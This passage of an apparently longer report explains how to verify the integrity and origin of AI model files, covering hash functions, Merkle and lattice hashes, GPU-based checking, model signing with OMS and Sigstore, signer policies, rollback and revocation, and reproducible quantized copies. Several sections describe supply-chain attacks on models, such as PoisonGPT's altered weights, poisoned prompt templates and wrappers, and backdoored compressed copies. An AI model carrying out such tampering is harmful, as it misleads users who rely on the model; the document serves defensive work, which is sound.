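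Researchers have produced collisions for MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either. A registry that still relied on them would be more exposed to its suppliers, who could prepare two files with the same hash, than to intruders, who would have to match the hash of an existing file. Weight files may also suit a collision attack, because a supplier could probably set a small number of weights to arbitrary values without much effect on the model's behaviour.

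Preimage resistance lets a developer publish a secret model's digest without revealing the weights. It protects a short system prompt less well, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare the digests.

Two models could also share a digest by accident. Among n models there are about n²/2 pairs. If SHA-256 digests behave like random 256-bit numbers, each pair matches with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so the chance of at least one match is approximately:

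p ≈ n² / 2²⁵⁷

Hugging Face's hub has roughly two million models. For that number, n² is 4 × 10¹², or about 2⁴², so the chance of a collision is about 2⁻²¹⁵, or 2 in 10⁶⁵. If each model had 100 files and every file counted separately, the chance would be 10,000 times greater, but still only about 2 in 10⁶¹.

### Sequential hashes, Merkle trees and lattice hashes

A hash function processes a large file in small blocks. Gan and Ghodsi compare three ways of combining the blocks into one digest. The three differ in how much work can run in parallel and how much computation a small change to the file requires.

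SHA-256 normally processes a file in order, in blocks of 64 bytes. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, then mixes each later block with the result of the previous step, so a processor with thousands of cores can use only one of them on each file. Each of the hospital's 30 weight files holds about 4.7 GB, or some 73 million blocks.

A Merkle tree removes this dependence. The program hashes every block separately, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. With eight blocks, the eight digests become four, then two, then one. If someone changes the fifth block, the program hashes that block again and repeats only the three pairings between it and the root.

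A lattice hash adds the digests together instead of pairing them in a tree. For blocks M₁ to Mₖ and an ordinary hash function h, the formula is:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

The program splits each digest into equal parts of d bits and adds the corresponding parts of different digests. It takes each sum mod q, where q = 2ᵈ, which drops any carry beyond d bits. For example, with two parts of 4 bits each (q = 16), if block A has the digest (3, 14) and block B has (9, 5), their sum is (12, 3), because 14 + 5 = 19, which is 3 mod 16. To replace B with a block C whose digest is (1, 7), the program subtracts B's digest from the total and adds C's. The result is (4, 5), the same as adding the digests of A and C from scratch.

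Addition gives the same total in any order, so an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the result. Gan and Ghodsi prevent this in models by hashing each block together with its position. An attacker who can choose many blocks may also look for a combination that adds up to the right total, so a lattice digest offers less protection than an ordinary digest of the same length.

The table shows what Alder Labs would have to hash again after retraining one layer of the hospital's model. The figures are calculated by assuming 80 equal layers of 1.75 GB each.

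| Method | Data to hash again | What Alder Labs must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential hash of all the weights | Up to 140 GB | Nothing, though a saved intermediate state would spare the part before the layer |
| Manifest of sequentially hashed files | One or two files of about 4.7 GB, then the manifest | The digest of each file |
| Merkle tree | 1.75 GB, then the pairings above it | The digests of the unchanged branches |
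| Lattice hash | 1.75 GB | The old total and the old layer's share of it |

These savings help a publisher that knows which layer it changed. The hospital still has to read all 140 GB to detect any change. Reusing earlier results for some layers would mean assuming those layers are unchanged, which is what the check is supposed to test.

### How long hashing takes

The largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and a listed size of 8,623 MB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor (CPU) took 26 seconds with the slowest hash function, which implies a speed of about 330 MB per second.

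At that speed, hashing the hospital's 140 GB would take about seven minutes. This estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to size, that the hospital has a similar processor and uses the slowest of the tested functions, that one core does all the work, and that the disks can supply data fast enough. It also depends on the listed size of GPT2-XL. At four bytes per parameter, that model would occupy only about 6.4 GB, and the estimate for the hospital would rise to over nine minutes.

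Seven minutes is a short delay if the hospital checks the model only once, when downloading it. The delay matters more if the hospital checks the model before every load, as Gan and Ghodsi recommend, because a server that restarts after a fault cannot handle requests until the check finishes.

A manifest has a separate hash for each file, so the hospital could shorten the wait without new hardware by using 30 cores to hash the 30 weight files at the same time. On the same assumptions, this would take about 14 seconds if the disks could deliver 10 GB per second. Many disks cannot, and reading the files would then take longer than hashing them.

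### Sentry

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes and checks a model on the graphics processor (GPU) as the model enters GPU memory. Some servers already load models straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU, so checking a model on the CPU would require sending it there first.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate thread, one of the many small tasks that a GPU runs at once. Other threads then combine the digests, using either a Merkle tree or lattice addition. One complication is that a model's layers end up scattered across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

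- Copying all the layers into one continuous area and hashing that. For GPT2-XL this took another 8,623 MB, doubling the memory needed.
- Hashing each layer separately and then combining the results. This gives a digest for every layer, so an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed only certain layers. It was usually the slowest method, especially for a small image model with 932 layers.
- Hashing the layers where they lie, using a table of their addresses. This was the fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

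On the main test GPU, the in-place method with a Merkle tree was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The top figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the speedups across all three methods were only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions that make them much faster at it. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-256 about 52 times as fast as the CPU.

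Gan and Ghodsi compared a tree on the GPU with a sequential hash on the CPU, so part of the gain comes from the tree rather than the GPU. A tree could also have used the 64 cores of their test machine's CPU. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion parameters. The hospital's model has about 44 times as many and would not fit in the 48 GB of memory on the main GPU in the tests, so the hospital would have to split the work over several GPUs or hash the model in pieces.

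Sentry also checks datasets, for which Gan and Ghodsi report speed-ups of up to 180 times. Training software usually shuffles its data, often mixing examples from several suppliers. A lattice hash suits this because the result doesn't depend on the order in which examples are added. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and, after the last example, compares it with that supplier's signed digest.

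The 180-fold speedup applies only to the authentication step. Loading, checking and preparing the data together became up to 27 times faster for a set of 50,000 small images and up to 10 times faster for a set of 40,000 texts. A weakness of the design is that the total is complete only after a full pass through the data, so the model has already trained on a tampered example by the time the mismatch appears. The developer can then discard the result.

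### Intel's scheme

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), by two Intel researchers, proposes a similar system for a wider range of hardware. It describes programs that compute SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashes on Intel's GPUs and combine them in a Merkle tree. If a model is too big for GPU memory, the system loads and hashes one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds the tree from the pieces' digests. This would let the hospital check 140 GB on a smaller GPU.

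Their main security argument is that checking a model already in GPU memory leaves less opportunity to tamper with it between the check and its use. If a CPU checks the model and then copies it to a GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could alter the weights in between. To show that the check itself ran as intended, the system would rely on hardware features that the two researchers say are still to come.

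The evidence on speed is thin. Spoczynski and Melara write that their system cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they give no timings for particular models. Some of their estimates also conflict. They put CPU hashing of 100 GB at several minutes, which fits Gan and Ghodsi's measurements, but elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to about 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

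They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could only apply to data already in GPU memory. They put the speed of the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, so the transfer alone would take about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte, or more than four seconds for the hospital's model.

One of the code examples reads the model file and hashes its contents on the GPU, then opens the file a second time to load the model. If an attacker replaced the file between the two reads, the check would still pass and the program would load the replacement, which is the kind of attack the design is meant to prevent. A safer program would load the model from the same bytes it had hashed.

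### Hashing files and hashing tensors

That example hashes the bytes of a file, whereas Sentry hashes tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. The two methods therefore produce different digests for the same model.

Besides the weights, a weight file usually has a header that gives each tensor's name, shape and position, and it may include descriptive notes or padding. Another format arranges this information differently, so saving the same weights in a new format produces different bytes and a different digest. Even within one format, a tool might store the tensors in another order or divide them into 15 files instead of 30. Each of these changes alters the root digest in the hospital's registry without affecting what the model computes.

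A tensor digest can stay the same after such changes because the program hashes the numbers after loading them. If Alder Labs published one, the hospital could convert the files and still confirm that every weight was the same. The digest would not help verify a quantized copy, because quantization changes the numbers.

Tensor digests need stricter rules than file digests. The rules must fix the order of the tensors and how the program represents each number, and they should also cover names and shapes. Sentry's published algorithms hash only the numbers, so if someone swapped the names of two tensors of equal size without moving the numbers, the digest would stay the same but the model would use the wrong weights in both places.

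Sentry's three methods divide or combine the blocks differently, so they will generally give different digests for the same model. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four types of NVIDIA GPU computed identical digests, but a publisher and a user must still use the same method, hash function and block size for their digests to match.

File and tensor digests also protect a model at different stages. A program can compute a file digest without opening the model, which matters for formats such as pickle that can run an attacker's code when opened. A tensor digest cannot prevent this because the program must load the model first, but it can detect changes made after the files leave the disk. The hospital already checks the files on arrival and before loading, and could add a tensor check where its hardware allows.

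### Files outside the manifest

A digest can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. A digest of the weight tensors does not cover the tokenizer or chat template, and a manifest does not cover anything its author chose to skip.

Some files can sensibly be left off the list. Sigstore's library ignores the files that the version-control program Git uses for its own records, and lets a publisher exclude other paths. Its documentation describes these as files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute, but small text files are easy to misjudge. Users should also check for added files, because a program that only looks up the files on the list won't detect an extra one.

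Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show the risk in an experiment in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They changed only the files around a model and left its weights alone. These files were configuration data, prompt templates and wrappers, which are short programs that prepare a user's message and edit the reply. For safety, the changes were harmless, such as adding a banner or disclaimer to the answer.

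The researchers tested 15 deployments, including open-weight models, models that read images, and commercial services. With no defence, the altered behaviour appeared in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. When they followed the common practice of signing the weights or software packages but not the wrappers and configuration, it still appeared in 73 to 82 per cent of cases.

These percentages need some caution because it is unclear why the rate fell at all. A signature that does not cover a file should have no effect on changes to it. The researchers attribute rates below 100 per cent to the way software displays, reads and filters the answers, but that does not explain the difference between the two conditions. The main finding does not depend on the exact rates, because an unchanged weight file has the same digest whatever happens to the files beside it.

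Ordinary performance tests would probably have missed the changes. On a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent. On a test of sorting news articles, it rose slightly.

Arif and colleagues conclude from how signatures work that signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, blocks the attack, but they did not measure this. The conclusion holds when someone alters the files after the original publisher has signed a manifest that includes the templates and configuration, but not if the user trusts the attacker's signature on the altered bundle.

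Even a complete manifest from Alder Labs cannot cover files that the hospital adds. The hospital's registry entry already gives the digest of its system prompt, and it should also give the digest of any program that prepares requests or edits replies.

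## How a signature ties a model to its publisher

A manifest identifies a model's files but not who released them. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format ties the files to their publisher with a separate signature file, which the publisher distributes alongside the model. For the hospital's model, this file would be a few kilobytes. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so it works for any model format. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this to storing the signature inside the model, because that would require a different method for each format.

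### What an OMS file contains

The central part of the signature is the manifest, which is written as an in-toto statement, a common format for making claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the version of the format, the subjects (a name and a digest for each item), the predicate type (what kind of claim follows) and the predicate (the claim itself). In a model's signature, the subjects are its files. Other people can make claims about the same digests. For example, a testing laboratory could list the hospital's 37 files as subjects and put a test score in the predicate. The developers of Sigstore's signing library plan to put model cards in the predicate.

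Red Hat explains that a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) keeps the statement and its signature in one file, so users don't have to manage two. The signature covers the statement's exact bytes, which matters because two programs may space the same text differently. It also covers a content-type label, so nobody can pass off a signed message of one type as another.

The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material a recipient's software needs to check the signature. This verification material may be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a short-lived certificate with an entry from a public log. Publishers use the same bundle format for all three, even if they don't use Sigstore's services.

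The bundle cannot establish trust by itself, because an intruder who replaces the model can replace the signature and public key too. The user therefore has to supply something obtained elsewhere, and what that is depends on the signing method.

### Signing with a key pair

In the simplest method, Alder Labs creates a private key and a public key once and uses them for years. It gives the public key to the hospital, perhaps with the contract. To sign version 1.2, its software hashes the files, builds the statement, signs it with the private key and writes the bundle.

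On 3 August the hospital's software takes as inputs the model, the signature file and the public key from the contract. It first checks the signature on the statement, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. It checks the signature first because comparing hashes is useful only if the list has a valid signature.

The library's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, uses elliptic-curve keys for this method. Alder Labs picks a secret number d and publishes Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on a standard curve and dG means G added to itself d times. Nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q, though a large quantum computer could. To sign a statement with digest z, the software picks a fresh secret number k, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and calculates:

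s = (z + r·d) / k mod n

Here n is the number of different points that repeated addition of G produces. The signature is the pair (r, s). The hospital computes (z/s)G + (r/s)Q, which it can do without knowing d or k. Substituting dG for Q turns this sum into ((z + r·d)/s)G, which is kG, so its horizontal coordinate should be r. If anyone has changed a file and updated the statement to match, z is different and the check fails.

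### Signing with a certificate

A company with thousands of customers cannot easily give each one its public key, so a certificate authority can sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to the company. Another authority may have certified the first, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the user already trusts. The hospital's software checks each link from the root down to the publisher's key, then uses that key to check the model's signature as before.

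The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues published with OMS takes a root certificate but no publisher's name, so if the hospital supplied the root of an authority that certifies many companies, any of them could apparently sign a model that passes. The hospital should either use a root that covers only the intended publisher or compare the certificate's fingerprint (its digest), which the tool can display.

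The source of the certificate matters too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC, the company's own catalogue. An intruder who controlled all of NGC could replace all three. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it through another channel, would notice the change.

### Signing with Sigstore

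Sigstore removes the long-lived private key. Suppose an engineer at Alder Labs uses it to sign version 1.3 in January. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the steps:

1. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory.
2. The engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which returns a signed token for the account.
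3. The program sends the token, the public key and proof that it holds the private key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account and states which provider vouched for it. Fulcio also publishes the certificate in a log.
5. The program signs the statement. It never writes the private key to disk.
6. The program records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and adds the log entry to the bundle.

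The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Suppose it was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on 11 January and the hospital checks the model a week later. The hospital's software confirms that the certificate leads back to Sigstore's root, that it gives the account and provider the hospital expects, and that the signature matches. It then confirms that the log's timestamp falls within those ten minutes, which means the certificate was valid when the engineer signed, although it has since expired.

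Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, so it can prove that it holds an entry by supplying the digests that connect the entry to the root. The file that Trail of Bits signed in its demonstration received entry number 6,052,228. A tree of about that size has 23 levels, so the proof needs at most 23 digests, or 736 bytes.

A log can expose misconduct only if someone reads it. Publishers should look for signatures they did not make, and outsiders should check that Rekor, Sigstore's log, never drops or alters an entry. Sigstore acknowledges that misbehaviour by its own services might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. It also says that Rekor's operator could more easily forge timestamps over short periods than over long ones.

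A public log also reveals that a particular account signed something at a particular time, which a company working on a secret model may not want. Such a company can run a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders may then be unable to monitor the log.

| Method | What the publisher must protect | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | A private key, for years | The public key |
| Certificate | A private key, until the certificate expires | A trusted root certificate |
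| Sigstore | The account or automated process that signs | The expected account and identity provider |

### Whose signature to accept

Before checking anything, the hospital has to decide whose signature it will accept for each model. Sigstore's library has default settings for signing but none for verification, because its developers saw no sensible choice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that users compare the signer with a written policy before checking the files.

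IBM's rule for verifying its Granite models is that the signer must be Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. The rule specifies the login service because a different one might issue a token for the same address with weaker checks. A policy of accepting any valid Sigstore signature would be useless, since anyone with a Google account can make one. Accepting signatures only from people at IBM would be better, but would still allow any employee with a company login to sign.

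A publisher can have an automated workflow, rather than a person, sign its releases. The certificate then identifies the code repository, the workflow file and the branch, and a check for that identity rejects a model that an employee signs from a laptop. However, Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, warns that an attacker who compromises such a workflow can publish a malicious release under the workflow's identity.

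The hospital's policy might look like this, with the Alder Labs entry invented as before:

| Model | Accept only | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-70B-Instruct 1.2 | Public key 51d0c7ae… | The contract with Alder Labs |
| IBM's Granite models | Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service | IBM's own documentation |
| NVIDIA's models in NGC | NVIDIA's signing certificate | A saved copy, confirmed with NVIDIA |

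None of these rules comes from the page that offers the model, where an intruder could change the model and the rule together.

According to Sigstore's documentation, maintainers no longer need to worry about distributing public keys, because the log makes certificates easy to find. In *Best practices for signature verification*, a message to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) objects that the designers of PGP, an older signing system, at least tried to solve key distribution, while those of newer tools have given up. He has a point, because the hospital still needs a trustworthy way to learn which account belongs to Alder Labs. However, an account name is easier to print in a contract and recognise than a key, and it can stay the same when keys change.

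### Adoption since 2023

In October 2023, Google proposed signing models with Sigstore and using SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built, to record how developers made each model. The proposal treated training as a kind of software build and the training data as an input to it. Google also wanted machine-learning frameworks to sign models when they save them and check the signatures when they load them, and model hubs to put a badge on signed models.

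*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, 2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software, and concluded that registry managers have an important role. They can require signatures or make signing easy, whereas an individual developer gains little from signing if no users check the signatures.

NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in NGC in March 2025. The OpenSSF working group released version 1.0 of the signing library on 4 April. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) states that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face then showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended. The group published the OMS format on 25 June. NVIDIA says it has used OMS since March, so its earliest signatures must have used a forerunner of the published format.

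In a post about version 1.0, Google (2025) claimed that signing during training and checking before every use could prevent most of the compromises in its supply chain diagram. Google counted points on the diagram without weighting them by how likely an attack is. Signing does not detect poisoned training data, which Banerjee and Aarne rank first.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how hubs could check a signature when a developer uploads a model, show the result on the model's page, or sign models that arrive unsigned. A hub's own signature would be weaker evidence because it would show only what the hub received and would not reveal tampering before the upload.

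NGC already marks signed models with a badge. NVIDIA's example is the page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, but NVIDIA instructs users to check signatures against its own certificate. A badge on that page is therefore evidence that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match Meta's original release. To check that, a user would need a signature or digests from Meta.

On other hubs, developers can upload a signature file with the model, even if the hub does not use it. IBM's instructions follow this approach and have the user verify a downloaded copy. Among the major developers of open-weight models, NVIDIA and IBM publicly document signing their releases. Other developers may also sign theirs. An organisation can check whether a particular release is signed by looking for a signature file and for a page on the developer's own website that states which signer to accept.

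Signing appears to be uncommon across open hubs as a whole. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many model repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from. Arif and colleagues write that developers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and configuration as files that anyone may edit. Neither source gives a percentage.

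The software is still maturing. IBM calls its signing experimental, Red Hat's *Model Transparency* labels the company's build of the tool a "Tech Preview", and the project still lists version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as "Alpha". In March 2026, OpenSSF (2026) announced new groups on the history of models over their life cycle and on using GPUs to check models.

### The coalition's maturity levels

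The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper on 29 September 2025. The paper recommends OMS and describes three levels of maturity, so that an organisation can start with simple signatures and add more later.

At level 1, the publisher signs the model as a fixed set of files. The hospital can then confirm only that the 37 files are the ones Alder Labs signed.

Level 2 adds links between models. Alder Labs would sign a claim that Alder-70B-Instruct 1.2 came from the base model with root digest c83e05b1…. If the base model had its own signature, the hospital could follow the chain of signatures back. The signatures make the model's recorded history hard for an outsider to alter, but the hospital still has to trust that Alder Labs' claim is true.

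At level 3, signed statements also describe the training process, the data, test results and compliance in a form that software can read. The hospital's servers could then refuse any model that lacked, for example, a signed safety test from an approved laboratory. OMS supports level 1 now. When the format was released, its field for additional information was not yet fully supported, so the higher levels depend partly on work that the project had only planned.

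The paper recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends and again on publication. If a developer signed only on publication, an insider could replace the weights in the weeks after training, and the developer would unknowingly sign the replacement. Two signatures let an auditor compare the published model with the one that finished training. Anyone who later fine-tunes or compresses the model should sign the result too.

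The paper goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could help Alder Labs show that someone else altered a model that caused harm. But if the harmful model was the one Alder Labs released, the signature is evidence against the company.

### Stolen keys and accounts

If a thief copies Alder Labs' private key, the company must persuade every user to stop trusting that key. The theft also casts doubt on the company's genuine signatures, because a plain signature has no independent proof that it was made before the theft.

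The company can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it, which the library supports. The device normally prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the signing computer may still be able to make it sign a malicious model. Attackers have also extracted keys from some security hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a report on encrypted weights, notes that a valid signature cannot show whether its key has been stolen.

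Sigstore leaves no lasting key to steal, so the thief needs the engineer's account or control of the workflow. The resulting signature is just as valid, but it appears in the public log, where Alder Labs can find it, disown it and use the timestamps to separate it from genuine releases. The log does not protect a user who downloads the malicious model within minutes, but the hospital spent five weeks testing version 1.2, and a similar delay would give Alder Labs time to warn it.

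In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds then signed the result through its normal process. The coalition cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but it is a better example of a compromised build process, and short-lived keys would not have helped. SLSA addresses this kind of attack by requiring build systems that resist tampering and record what went into each release.

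### Look-alike identities

An attacker can register an account as "Alder-Labs-AI", upload an altered model and sign it correctly. Fulcio confirms that the signer controls the account, not that the account belongs to the company it names. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, researchers altered an open-weight model to give false answers and uploaded it under a misspelling of its developer's name, EleutherAI. Infosecurity Magazine has also reported on a malicious repository that imitated OpenAI (linked from its article *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

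Google argued in 2023 that signing would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because an altered model would either fail the check or lead investigators to the attacker. But the check would fail only for a user who had specified EleutherAI's real identity, and investigators might find only a disposable account. The remedy is the exact-match policy described above, and software should show the signer's full identity instead of a badge that says only "signed".

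### Old and withdrawn versions

In a rollback attack, an intruder at the hub serves an old version, whose signature is still valid, to everyone who asks for the latest release. Sigstore lets users verify a model even after the certificate expires. This is convenient for archives, but it also means that old versions never stop passing verification.

In The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software securely, the publisher regularly signs a small file that lists the current versions and expires after a short time. A user's software rejects a list that has expired or is older than one it has already received. Sigstore applies TUF's principles to its own root keys, but an OMS signature on a model does not include such a list, so the publisher or hub would have to provide one.

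The hospital's registry gives it partial protection. The hospital's servers accept only the approved root digest, so nobody can return them to version 1.2 once the hospital has moved to version 1.3 and stopped accepting the old digest. This check also stops an intruder from substituting a different model that Alder Labs signed. The registry does not help with a first download, when the hospital has no approved digest and must ask the publisher which version is current.

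If Alder Labs discovers a backdoor in version 1.2 and withdraws it, existing copies will still pass verification. Revoking the company's long-lived key would also affect every other model signed with that key. With Sigstore, revoking the certificate would have no effect, because it has already expired and users check only whether it was valid at the time of signing.

The hospital needs a signed list of withdrawn digests that its servers check before each load. The list should have an expiry date, or an intruder could keep supplying an old copy that omits the latest withdrawals. The hospital must also decide what happens when the list is unavailable. If the servers refuse to load anything, a network fault could stop work on the wards, but if they load models without checking, someone who blocks the connection can keep a dangerous model in service. A short grace period would be a reasonable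 compromise for software that drafts letters for doctors to read.

For models with secret weights, a publisher might enforce withdrawal by withholding the decryption key. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, released a preview of a standard called Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the publisher's conditions, and the publisher can later end access. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE ran the exchange on real hardware, but the 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic check. Publishers cannot use this approach to recall open weights already downloaded.

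### Checks that nobody runs

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking the signatures on the way to the servers is still a manual step. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that people skip such steps because a signature adds some work and has almost no visible benefit when nothing has gone wrong. The obvious remedy is to check signatures automatically, either when a framework loads a model, as Google proposed in 2023, or in the software that serves it.

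Automation can also fail without anyone noticing. According to an unofficial copy of Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, the command-line tool in version 1.0 reported success even when signature verification had failed. A pipeline that relied on that result could have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. An organisation can guard against similar faults by regularly testing that its checking system refuses to load a deliberately altered model.

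Settings can weaken the check too. Since version 1.1.0, users have been able to ignore files in the model's folder that are missing from the manifest. This is useful for someone who keeps notes beside a model, but it also means the check can miss files that an intruder has added. NVIDIA's *signing agent skills*, a guide to using OMS for packages of instructions and code for AI agents, says that strict verification should fail when someone adds unsigned files. The hospital should apply the same rule to models. Newer signatures also list the files that the publisher chose to leave out, and the hospital should read that list.

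A gap between checking and loading, like the one in Intel's example code, has also affected released software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Zafran found such flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading models. In one case, the library checked a configuration file and then made a second request, leaving about 0.3 seconds in which an attacker could change the repository. The check concerned unreviewed code, but signature checks also need to guard against changes between checking and loading. Hugging Face fixed the flaws Zafran found in Diffusers on 1 May 2026.

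### A publisher that signs a harmful model

A model can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. If it harms patients, investigators can use its signature to connect the harm to a release and find other models from the same signer, but the signature doesn't protect the first patients affected.

The hospital could accept only models with signatures from both the publisher and an independent laboratory. The laboratory would test the model and sign an in-toto statement containing its results and the same file digests. A dishonest publisher would then also have to deceive or corrupt the laboratory. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because tests can miss hidden triggers.

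Many people run a compressed copy made by someone other than the developer, and neither signature would cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that whoever makes such a copy can put a valid signature on it even if it contains a backdoor.

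## What happens when a signed model is converted, compressed or fine-tuned

Suppose the hospital wants to run Alder-70B-Instruct on smaller machines. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 35 GB instead of 140 GB. Alder Labs publishes only the 16-bit version, but a volunteer on a model hub offers a 4-bit copy. Alder Labs' signed manifest doesn't include that copy's digest, so the hospital has nothing to compare the digest with.

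Such copies are common because llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, needs models in its own file format, GGUF. Someone has to convert each new model, and usually compresses it at the same time. Other people merge or fine-tune models. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it, and the converter is often a third party between them.

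The volunteer's signature on the 4-bit copy would show who made the copy, but not whether it is faithful to Alder Labs' weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

Developers of ordinary software already do this with reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get the same program, byte for byte. More than 96 per cent of the packages in one recent version of the Debian operating system can be reproduced this way. Liu and Tsai investigated whether outsiders could check compressed models in the same way.

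### What goes into a quantized file

Liu and Tsai describe quantization as a transformation T that produces a file Q from five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor.
- C is the calibration data, called an importance matrix. It records which weights matter most when the model processes a sample text.
- M is everything in the file besides the weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
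- E is the environment: the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

The main measure, the Independent Verifiability Rate, is the share of published files that an outsider can recreate bit for bit from the disclosed inputs. A file fails if its publisher leaves out a necessary detail, even if the file would be easy to recreate with that detail.

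In August 2026, researchers surveyed the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers looked for the inputs in the header of one representative file per repository and in the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for users.

None of the 198 passed. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available, but no file or card recorded the full environment. Nineteen cards listed the version of llama.cpp, and none listed the compiler or processor used to build it. The figure of 148 is generous because it includes fine-tuned models for which only the parent's weights are public. It falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply full-precision weights.

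GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. The zero result therefore measures what publishers disclose, and is weak evidence about whether a determined outsider could recreate the files by guessing the missing details.

### Recreating eight files

Liu and Tsai tried this with four Qwen models, all published by bartowski, whose cards include more detail than most. Each model came in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version, for eight target files. They recreated one of the eight using only the information in the cards. They then supplied two missing details.

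The first was the recipe, meaning the precision used for each tensor. The cards named a standard preset, but for the three newer models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the preset would. The researchers read the actual precision of each tensor from the header of the published file. The publisher offers the smallest model in 23 compressed versions, and the researchers could recreate none of them from the card but all 23 once they had the recipe.

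The second was a compiler setting that controls how the processor rounds. When calculating a × b + c, a processor can round the product and then the sum, or round only once, at the end. With a = 1.23, b = 4.56, c = −5.60 and three significant digits, rounding twice gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding once gives 0.0088. Quantization stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale that converts short codes back into approximate weights. A tiny rounding difference can make the program select a different scale for a block, which changes the codes stored in it.

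By default, the compiler combined the two operations on arm64 processors, such as Apple's recent chips, but not on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. In a separate test, turning the combined operation off made results from the two processor types match in all four compression formats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750 with the operation off. That 0.06 per cent increase is within the range of chance, although the researchers tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one body of text.

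With both details supplied, they recreated seven of the eight files on x86 and five on arm64. The 4-bit version of the oldest model failed on both. The llama.cpp release that produced it compiles differently depending on the build machine's processor, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it. Two 8-bit files also failed on arm64, each because blocks of zeros in one tensor had different codes for the same values.

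They could not recreate the calibration data. Starting from the same text and the same version of the program, they computed an importance matrix in which none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published one. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005 per cent, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just a description of how it was made.

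The comparisons also covered only the weights. Liu and Tsai left out each GGUF file's metadata because the quantization program writes local file paths into it. The metadata also contains the chat template, so a user who repeated their test would still need to check the template separately.

### A signed list of inputs

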